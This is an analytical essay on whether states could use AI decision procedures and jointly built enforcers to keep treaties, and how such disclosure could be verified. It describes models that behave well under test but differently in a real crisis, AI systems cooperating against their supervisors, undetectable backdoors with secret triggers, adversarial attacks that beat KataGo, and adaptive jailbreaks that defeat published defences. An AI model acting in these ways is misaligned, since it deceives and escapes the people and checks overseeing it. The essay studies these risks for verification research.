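For a long time, few programs could understand much of one another's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where each program received its opponent's code, the top three entries did not use it and moved at random. Language models can read code, so researchers can now study these games with players that were not written specifically to play them.

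Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand a strategy from its code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but these programs were short and mostly not written to deceive, and a state that misread one procedure in eight would be taking a large risk.

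In their second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then rewrote them after seeing the opponent's last version. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both. The programs examined each other's code most in the first of the ten rounds and afterwards relied more on how the opponent had behaved. Some of the cooperation therefore probably came from ordinary reciprocity, which states can already practise without disclosing code.

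Glass used strategies written in plain English, which is closer to how a government might publish a doctrine. In each of 81 pairings, a language model read both strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money with the second or keep it all. The strategy "share if the other would share with me" scored highest, at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping the money. Two other models made the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

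That agreement depended on the model that acted as judge. When two players both follow the rule "share if the other would share with me", they could both share or both take without breaking it. The judge resolved this as sharing, which Glass describes as a feature of the judge rather than of the strategies. Rival states would have to agree on a judge that does the same. Two of the other leading strategies were cooperative in spirit but took from each other, because one punished players who were generous to exploiters and the other protected those players. Governments with different but reasonable ideas about whom to punish could come into conflict in the same way.

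Other experiments gave models binding agreements instead of visible code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which selfish choices lead to a bad result for everyone. It scored the results on a scale where 0 per cent is what players earn if all defect and 100 per cent is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| One game, no help | 7% |
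| Changing partners, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

The mediator is the nearest thing here to a treaty-enforcing AI, because it publishes its plan in advance and can cooperate on behalf of players who delegate to it while punishing those who do not. The players themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Results varied a lot between models. With a mediator, the older GPT-4o scored 24 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 87 per cent. In simulated populations where successful models became more common, repeated games, mediators and contracts all brought the score close to 100 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements, as expected from the folk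 theorems.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested deals that take longer to carry out. Two copies of a model crossed a small board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with the red chips and the other with the blue, so on many boards at least one needed the other's chips. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but either could break the promise once it had benefited. The researchers then let them negotiate binding contracts. Some contracts were turned into code that transferred chips automatically, while others stayed in plain language and another model interpreted them at each turn.

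Across 80 boards and six models, contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The models did poorly on boards where one player could finish alone and the other depended on that player, the situation most like a treaty between unequal powers. In both studies, the experimenters' software carried out the agreements and no player could resist it. The results therefore suggest that AI agents can use an enforcer well, but they are not evidence that states could build one.

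### From short programs to governments

Military AI systems would probably include large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. Each method of cooperation is harder to use with such systems.

Comparing texts is the easiest method to transfer to states, since a computer can check whether two files of weights are identical. Two governments could do this if they used the same model from a shared laboratory, as Goldstein and Salib propose. But each government would give its copy different instructions and intelligence. Matching files would also show only that the models were the same, and two identical models could both be built to attack.

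Proving that a large language model will honour a treaty is much further off, and nobody knows how to do it. Even for short programs, Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics, most of it written by AI. They had to work out what the programs would do without running them, because the proof searches would take impractically long. They could not settle some pairs of programs, because the answers depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. They hope that research on the inner workings of neural networks will eventually let AI systems reason about each other, but they say much remains to be done.

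A state could simulate its rival's model if it had a copy. To predict what the model would do in a crisis, though, it would also need the secret reports the model would be reading. Testing the model on many imaginary crises would help, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can behave well on every test its rival runs and differently everywhere else. A model could do this if it could tell a test from a real crisis.

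Complete transparency may not be necessary. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2022) studies games in which each program learns only how similar its rival is to itself. Governments might be more willing to share a similarity score than their models, though someone they both trusted would have to calculate it.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about which of the eight programs it faced. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, all of them defected if disclosure removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed far less disclosure, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs,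 but a government whose survival was at stake would presumably require a high level of confidence.

The content of a state's disclosure matters as much as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which each player settles on a single program are those of the original game. In the weapons game, both states deploy even if neither makes a secret change, because each knows that the other could. A state would therefore need to prove that the code it disclosed is the code it runs. Even honest disclosure might show a rival how to exploit the procedure.

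The theory also assumes that the program makes the final decision. A real president could overrule it, replace it the following year or attack with forces it did not control. The rival would therefore want to predict the whole government, most of which is not software. Two military systems that could read each other well might also find deals that suited neither government. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about the more general risk of AI systems cooperating with each other against the people supervising them.

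A more practical design might use the neural network only to analyse intelligence and give advice, and have a short, published program control one specific act, such as releasing money from escrow or unlocking a weapon. Experts on both sides could read that program and perhaps prove some of its properties. But if the program acted on the network's assessment that a rival had broken the treaty, the rival would still have to trust the network.

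## Does revealing a military decision procedure invite exploitation?

A threat to retaliate deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about commitments in general in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). That year the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer wired to destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn opposed building it, largely because nobody could control it after a mistake, but he listed persuasiveness among the qualities a deterrent needs. By this reasoning, a state with an automatic response should publish it.

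### The Soviet system that nobody announced

The Soviet Union built something close to Kahn's machine and kept it secret. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to piece together how it worked. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks nuclear missiles. If the station's instruments then detected both a loss of contact with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the station would transmit a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would broadcast the order while flying over the missile fields for about half an hour, and the missiles below would launch without any action by local crews.

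American intelligence tracked a test of the system in November 1984 but saw what looked like two ordinary missile launches 40 minutes apart. So an American planner hoping to paralyse the Soviet arsenal by killing its commanders would have had no reason to reconsider. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had spent his career on such systems, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). At least one official had seen the problem at the time. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) published a 1985 document in which the head of the Central Committee's military industry department urged a fully automated retaliatory system, "with a notification to the adversary".

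The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), reports that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. He adds that they also built it to deter themselves. A leader who is sure of being able to retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and that benefit does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system. Perimeter is therefore an imperfect test of the case for disclosure.

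Accounts still differ on how automatic Perimeter was. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces says that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger a launch with nobody pushing a button, but only after someone had switched the system on in a crisis. Blair describes a small team carrying out some mechanical steps. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on David E. Hoffman's website, the designers dropped the fully automatic version for one that left the decision to three duty officers in a bunker. Podvig says that Perimeter is only a communications system and that the automatic version was never built.

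The disagreement may not matter much for deterrence. An attacker who thinks there is a fair chance of automatic retaliation has good reason to hold back, so announcing that the system existed could have achieved most of what Yarynich wanted. Revealing the details would have helped an attacker more, because the attacker could have targeted the radio station or tried to jam its signals.

### Staying just under the threshold

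A published rule also shows a rival how far it can exceed a limit without being punished. Suppose a treaty limits missile launchers, and an automatic rule imposes sanctions when a state has more than 100 above its limit. The margin allows for imprecise satellite counts. If each extra launcher benefits the rival, it will build exactly 100 above its limit without triggering sanctions. It could do the same with every other limit in the treaty.

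Perimeter was less exposed to this because an attack too small to trigger it would probably have left the General Staff alive and able to order retaliation in the usual way. Publishing a threshold is riskier when nobody has the authority or the will to respond to smaller violations. An automated enforcer could easily create that situation if governments came to assume that any act it didn't respond to was allowed.

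### Finding inputs that make a model fail

A neural network has weaknesses that its owner may not know about, and a rival with a copy can take its time searching for them. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs have been far stronger than the best humans for about a decade.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary. It used legal moves to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. The researchers could have KataGo's network evaluate any position, as often as they liked, and could play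 against it as many times as training required, but they did not use its weights. A skilled human player on the team learned the trick from the game records and won without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but the researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

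| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Training on positions built to resemble the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Go is also an easier setting for a defender than war, because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board.

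More recent results for language models are mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompts designed to make models misbehave. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content provided strong protection against general-purpose attacks in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break them.

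A company defending a chatbot can keep the model's weights private, watch for suspicious users and fix a weakness when someone finds one. A state that gave a rival its military model would lose the first two advantages. It could still fix weaknesses, but the rival would then hold an outdated version and could not easily tell a repair from a change of policy.

Secrecy does not remove the flaws. The Go attackers succeeded without reading any weights, so a government that hides its weights but lets a rival query the model without limit is still vulnerable. Disclosure to friendly experts might reveal a flaw before an enemy finds it. Ordinarily, though, a rival gets very few chances to test a state's military decisions, and each test is dangerous. Disclosure would let the rival run millions of trials in private and then use the best result once.

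### Exposing the forces behind the procedure

An adversary who reads the procedure "strike these bases if this radar goes silent" learns which bases are targets and that the radar is important. Weapons inspections pose a version of the same problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements.

In their model, state B could secretly arm, and state A wants assurance that it will not. B can open itself to monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also help A if the two sides fight. A deal can hold only if monitoring reveals enough to stop B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

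A simplified example shows that it can be impossible to pass both tests at once. Let q be the chance that monitoring catches B if it cheats. B gains 3 if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses 2 if A finds out, so it complies when 3(1 − q) is no more than 2q. This requires q to be at least 0.6. The deal is worth 5 to A. Attacking would be worth 4 if A knew nothing about B's defences, but what monitoring reveals about them raises that to 4 + 2q. A therefore keeps the deal only if q is 0.5 or less, and no level of monitoring satisfies both states. If the military information inspectors gathered were worth half as much to A, attacking would be worth 4 + q, and any q from 0.6 to 1 would satisfy both.

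Coe and Vaynman's full version runs over many periods. When B stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. In each period B can pay k for a chance λ of acquiring new arms. With those arms, fighting would be worth W to B, compared with the V it gets if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. S is the value the deal saves the two states, which A can use to reward B, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new arms become obvious. δ discounts the future.

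In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm as soon as it would without a deal, so signing would not weaken A militarily and would save both sides the expense of arming.

### What the historical cases show

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that had hidden the programmes also protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

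Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. It also feared that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. Disclosure can thus weaken a commitment to an ally as well as expose a state to a rival.

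One Cold War treaty succeeded with limited inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 relied on narrower inspections instead. These included a sensor outside a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the monitoring good enough.

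Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These rivalries were important, but fear of inspection may not have caused all the spending. Their cases also involve weapons and buildings, and no state in them disclosed how it would decide to use force.

Decision procedures probably face a worse version of the trade-off. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how hard it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply a state has built the technology into its armed forces and economy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this work to argue that states could monitor a ban on developing superintelligence, because the necessary data centres would stand out and could be kept separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman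 are pessimistic about controlling AI in general, because it will be spread throughout armies and economies. A procedure for using force draws on a state's intelligence, forces and plans, so the state has little chance of keeping it separate from military secrets.

### Disclosing less

One remedy for cases like the missile sensor is to reveal a property of the procedure and keep the rest secret. B could show that its procedure never fires first, or that it leaves A at least 0.4 of tomorrow's prize, without showing which sensors and weapons it relies on. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving a statement about a program while hiding its contents. However, A learns only what the statement covers, and will wonder why B chose it. Proof that the procedure never fires first would be little comfort if the procedure could cut off A's power supply. If the procedure is a large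 neural network, B may be unable to establish the property even for itself, as the Go results suggest. A program that is right in almost every ordinary position can still lose nearly every game to a trained attacker.

Randomised thresholds would address the rival that stops just short of the line. In the launcher example, suppose the rule picks its threshold at random between 0 and 100 and keeps the number secret. A rival that builds x extra launchers now has an x per cent chance of triggering sanctions. If it would then lose the launchers and pay a penalty of 60, its expected gain is

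x(1 − x/100) − 60x/100,

which is highest when x is 20. With a penalty of 100 or more, the rival does best to build none. The state would need to draw a new number regularly, because a rival that had crept up to 20 without a response would know that it could safely stay there.

Drawing a secret threshold at random makes the commitment less credible, because a rival can no longer tell an honest rule from a bluff by watching one case. If 30 extra launchers bring no response, the threshold may have been higher, or the state may have lost its nerve. The rival may also suspect that the state chose the number instead of drawing it. And a low draw would commit the state to imposing the full penalty for a tiny excess, perhaps one caused by a counting error, and its own allies might find that penalty hard to defend.

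A state could instead publish each procedure after replacing it. Rivals could then check whether the state had followed the old rule, and a long record of doing so would make its promises more believable. But the state could change its rule just when it became strong enough to benefit from breaking its promise, and its past record would not reveal the change. Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code need to read the current version. Publishing a retired procedure may also help rivals exploit its replacement. Wang and colleagues found that the attack they had developed against KataGo sometimes beat other Go programs it had never played, and a retired military model would probably share more with its successor than those programs shared with KataGo.

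The last possibility is to show the full procedure only to a jointly built enforcer, which would tell the rival only whether the procedure complied with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman note that such a trusted third party would in principle remove the trade-off. It could also carry out the conditional exchanges of secrets that DiGiovanni and Clifton studied. But the rival would have to accept the enforcer's finding on a matter of survival without seeing the evidence behind it. The disclosing state would have to believe that its rival could not infiltrate the enforcer the way the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Because the enforcer would hold both states' procedures, a single successful break-in could give one state the other's war plans and a working copy of the model to practise against.

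## How could a state prove that the disclosed procedure is the one it runs?

Suppose state B discloses a model that will leave state A 0.4 of tomorrow's prize, and A's experts test it and are satisfied. B could still run something else. Before relying on the disclosure, A needs evidence that B is using the model it showed, that the model runs on the machines B has declared, that nobody has altered it since, and that no other system takes the decisions.

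In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between declared and undeclared uses of computing power. They point out that a cheat will look for the weakest check, so verification is only about as strong as that check. Near-perfect evidence about B's declared machines would be of little use to A if B could easily hide another machine.

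### A fingerprint of the model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one number in the file produces a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. B can therefore publish the hash of its model's weights when it signs the treaty, and anyone who later receives a file can check whether it contains the same weights.

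B does not have to give A the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that B's data centre produce such fingerprints of all the code, models and data it uses. B would later reveal the originals inside a neutral data centre that both states build and guard together. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the fingerprints and run A's tests on them, and A would see only the results.

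A hash identifies a file, but B could run a different one. Besides the model's weights, the hash has to cover everything else that affects the decision, including the model's standing instructions, its settings and the software that turns its answer into an order. One altered line in that software could turn "hold fire" into "attack" without changing the weights. A hash also does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when A inspected it.

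### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets A check whether B is running the program whose hash it published. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each processor. When the machine loads a program, the processor computes the program's hash and uses the key to sign a report of the hash. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the one B published. A also sends a new random number with each request, and the processor includes it in the report so that B cannot reuse an old report.

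The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing it. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this, called "confidential computing". If the hardware is sound, attestation shows that a particular machine is running the disclosed model unaltered, with little loss of speed.

Attestation can also help locate the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that answer signals from servers in known places. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place.

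In 2025 several academic teams published physical attacks on widely used secure processors. The attacker places a small, fairly cheap device between the processor and its memory and exploits the data passing between them to defeat the protection. Some teams recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid report about a program that is not running.

Manufacturers generally reply that they did not design these protections to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That may satisfy a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, since the provider has little to gain by attacking its own customers. But B owns the machine and is also the party suspected of cheating. Its best engineers can take the server apart in private and destroy as many spare processors as they need to.

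A year before the 2025 attacks, Scher and Thiergart had warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) objects that trusted execution environments depend on proprietary hardware and remain open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A and B would also have to trust the manufacturer. If the chips came from an American company, China would have to believe that the US government had no copy of the keys.

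### Recomputing a sample of decisions

A could also check the outputs of B's model. B would log every input and output and publish a hash of the log. A would then choose some entries at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would run the disclosed model on the same inputs. If an output didn't match, something other than the disclosed model had probably produced it. B must publish the hash before A chooses, since otherwise it could run the disclosed model only on the entries it knew A would check.

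The rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, which is hard. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the log must include the random numbers used. Different machines also round numbers differently, and small differences can grow until the model produces a different sentence. Researchers have methods for removing these differences, but B would have to build those methods into its system from the start.

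If a share f of B's decisions come from a substitute model whose answers differ from the disclosed one's, the chance that n random checks catch at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the substitute makes 1 per cent of the decisions. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so A catches B about 95 per cent of the time. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so A could police a very large system with a few hundred checks.

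But a state planning to betray a treaty needs to run the substitute procedure only once, in a crisis. If B's system makes a million decisions a year and A checks 300, A has a 0.03 per cent chance of checking the one that mattered. To reach 95 per cent, A would have to recompute 950,000 of them. A could instead insist on checking every decision about the use of force, but it would learn of the betrayal only after B had acted.

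B might also leave the decision out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to prevent this by hashing and timestamping all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. B would later have to show that the work it declared accounts for all that traffic. The method needs no processor that both states trust, but it covers only data centres that A knows about.

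Recomputation also does not check whether the inputs are true. If B feeds its own model a fabricated report that A has attacked, the disclosed model may order retaliation, and the rerun will still match.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

B could use a zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) to show A that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model. B first commits to the model's weights with something like a hash. It then expresses the model's entire calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that every equation holds.

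Most of those equations are very long sums. The standard way to check one, the sumcheck protocol, relies on two different straight lines crossing at most once. Suppose B has committed to the line f(x) = 3 + 4x and claims that f(0) + f(1) is 12, when it is really 3 + 7 = 10. A asks B to send the line, and B has to send a false one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 5 + 2x. A then picks a random number, say 20. B's false line gives 45 there, so B must show that f(20) is 45. It can't, because the line it committed to gives 83.

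B would have escaped detection only if A had picked 1, where the two lines cross. That is very unlikely when A chooses from billions of numbers. In a real proof, the value at A's chosen point is a sum with half as many terms as the one before, so A and B repeat the step until only one value remains to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Other techniques hide the numbers that B sends in each round.

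The result doesn't depend on any chip manufacturer or on which machine did the work. For each decision that B proves, A gets very strong evidence that the committed model made the calculation and that nobody had altered it. A can check the proof in a few seconds at most, but B needs far longer to produce it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the computing resources that developers report for the main systems.

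| Model | Parameters | What B would prove | Reported speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | A whole generated text | 174 tokens a minute |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | A whole generated text | 86 tokens a minute |
| A model tested with zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over a 2,048-token prompt | About 13 minutes |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Generated text | 53 tokens a second (company claim) |

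A token is a word or part of one. The developers used different hardware and settings, so the rows are more useful for judging the scale of the problem than for ranking the systems. In published results, proving takes about 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. When Xia and colleagues tested one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, proving it took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. At a slowdown of 250 to 1,000 times, a decision that took B's model ten seconds would take between 42 minutes and nearly three hours to prove. A could use such proofs to audit last week's decisions, but they would be little help in a fast-moving crisis. The largest models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

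The claim in the last row, made by a company called Attestable, would change this if it held up. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cautions that, as of August 2026, outsiders could not rerun the tests and the company had not said which proof system it used. States should not yet rely on the claim for a treaty.

B could save computing time by offering a spot check instead of a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to a record of the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals one path through the network for checking. B would have to reveal the weights and internal values along that path, which a military might refuse to do.

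Even a full proof can mislead someone who doesn't know the weights. Xia and colleagues note that a provider could keep a model's advertised size but choose weights that make it work like a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. A could rule this out by inspecting the weights beforehand, but the software that makes the proofs needs inspection too. In a reworked version of one public system, Xia and colleagues found that altering the weights alone did not make the check fail, because the code never tied their values to the claim.

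### Guarding the machines

The remaining option is to stop B from tampering with the hardware. Inspectors from both states would examine the machines before B used them, seal them in enclosures that show any attempt to open them, and watch them with cameras and sensors. This would give A good evidence about which machines run the model. It would also make attestation more believable, since B could no longer attach a device to the memory without breaking a seal.

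Harack and colleagues assume inspection and continuous monitoring of this kind in both their main designs. One relies on the security features of existing AI chips, and the other on separate devices that record the traffic between machines. They think developers might build the separate devices within months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. The devices could also use older, simpler components, which the two states might manufacture together. An advanced AI chip is much harder to trust, because nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it.

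B may not want A to know where its military computers are, for the same reasons that Coe and Vaynman say make arms control rare. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the machines in containers that B could move to a secret location after inspection, while monitoring continued. They say this idea needs research. Baker and colleagues also list tamper-proof enclosures and suitable sensors as unsolved engineering problems.

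### The machine nobody declared

B can prove that it has a certain machine by showing it to A, but to prove that it has no other, it would have to account for every place where one might be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They describe how inspectors start from what a state declares and search for omissions. Inspectors also rely on the world's supply of AI chips being finite, which means that the more chips B can account for, the fewer it can be hiding.

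Smaller hidden facilities are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a facility's size by its number of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

| H100 chips | Power | What an observer outside would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
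| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One estimate puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 chips. It rests on a single public study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hid its facilities might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could put data centers on the seabed.

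Counting chips also leaves a large gap. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them and their essential parts.

These estimates mainly concern training advanced models, which takes thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could store the model and 16 would leave some memory for running it. The container in the table could hold six copies of a model that could replace B's declared one.

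Baker and colleagues largely leave small-scale uses like this out of their plan, and warn that they could go undetected within the margin of error of power meters and other sensors. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies might still expose a secret system, but that depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Running one hidden model would take only a small team.

The hidden system could also be a person, such as a general with sealed orders. A might do better to check how B's decisions are carried out. If B's missiles could launch only on an order signed by the declared machine, a hidden model could advise B but could not launch them. A would then need to inspect the locks on the missiles and confirm that B had no unlocked ones. Missiles are at least easier to count than chips. This approach would not prevent cyberattacks, which B could launch from almost any computer.

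### The succession problem

B will want to replace its model as AI improves, and each replacement will have a different hash. The treaty would therefore need to require that A inspect each new version before B uses it. A could delay B's military modernisation by approving updates slowly, and each update would give B another chance to hide something from the inspectors.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let B prove how it trained a successor it declared. Xia and colleagues describe a system that can prove a single fine-tuning step that adjusts a small part of an existing model. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. Training a large model from scratch would be much harder to prove.

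A successor that B did not declare would be the greater danger. B's bound model could keep to the treaty in every decision and still write code, produce training data or design chips for a model that was not built to follow it. Hashes, attestation and recomputation would all give the correct results, because the declared model would be behaving as it did when A tested it. Patell and Guest consider a rule that the model may help only with successors that carry the same restriction. This works only if the model can recognise forbidden work, and B could split the project into small tasks that looked like ordinary programming.

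The restriction may also be harder to build into each new generation. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of research, developers could probably get today's systems to follow agreed principles such as refusing to violate international agreements, but that doing the same for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult. The problem could therefore be worst when a successor is powerful enough to change the balance between A and B.

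Patell and Guest note that a rival may also expect the worst of whichever leaders control such a system, because no official has ever had the kind of power it might give them.

### How mature the tools are

Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, they rated verification "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. A military decision procedure has features of both, since the model may run in a data centre while its sensors and weapons are spread across the armed forces.

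In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart said that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every technical problem they identified, but expected states to be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based checks until research had advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

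More recently, Koopmanschap and Barten judged that inspectors could keep declared data centres within the rules, partly because they could cut the power if monitoring left any doubt. That safeguard suits a ban on training dangerous models, but it is much less useful for a disclosed decision procedure, because B would have to decide some other way if inspectors switched its machine off.

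## Could a jointly built enforcer secretly serve one side, or neither?

With a jointly built enforcer, A would not need to check which model B runs on its own machines. But each state would have to trust a system that its rival's engineers helped to make. One state's engineers could plant a backdoor, so that the enforcer acts fairly until it receives a secret trigger. The enforcer could also pick up a hidden loyalty in training, a more general tendency to favour one state. Or it could pursue aims that neither state chose.

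Governments have relied on rigged security equipment before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, including those of Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and used weaknesses in its machines to read customers' messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but the full story came out only in 2020. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought its machines. A state invited to share an enforcer could refuse for the same reason, so suspicion alone might prevent a deal.

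### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied the case of a customer who pays someone else to train a model. In their example, a bank orders a model that approves or rejects loans, and the supplier keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. If state A had such a key to a treaty enforcer, it could slightly change the data it reported and always pass as compliant.

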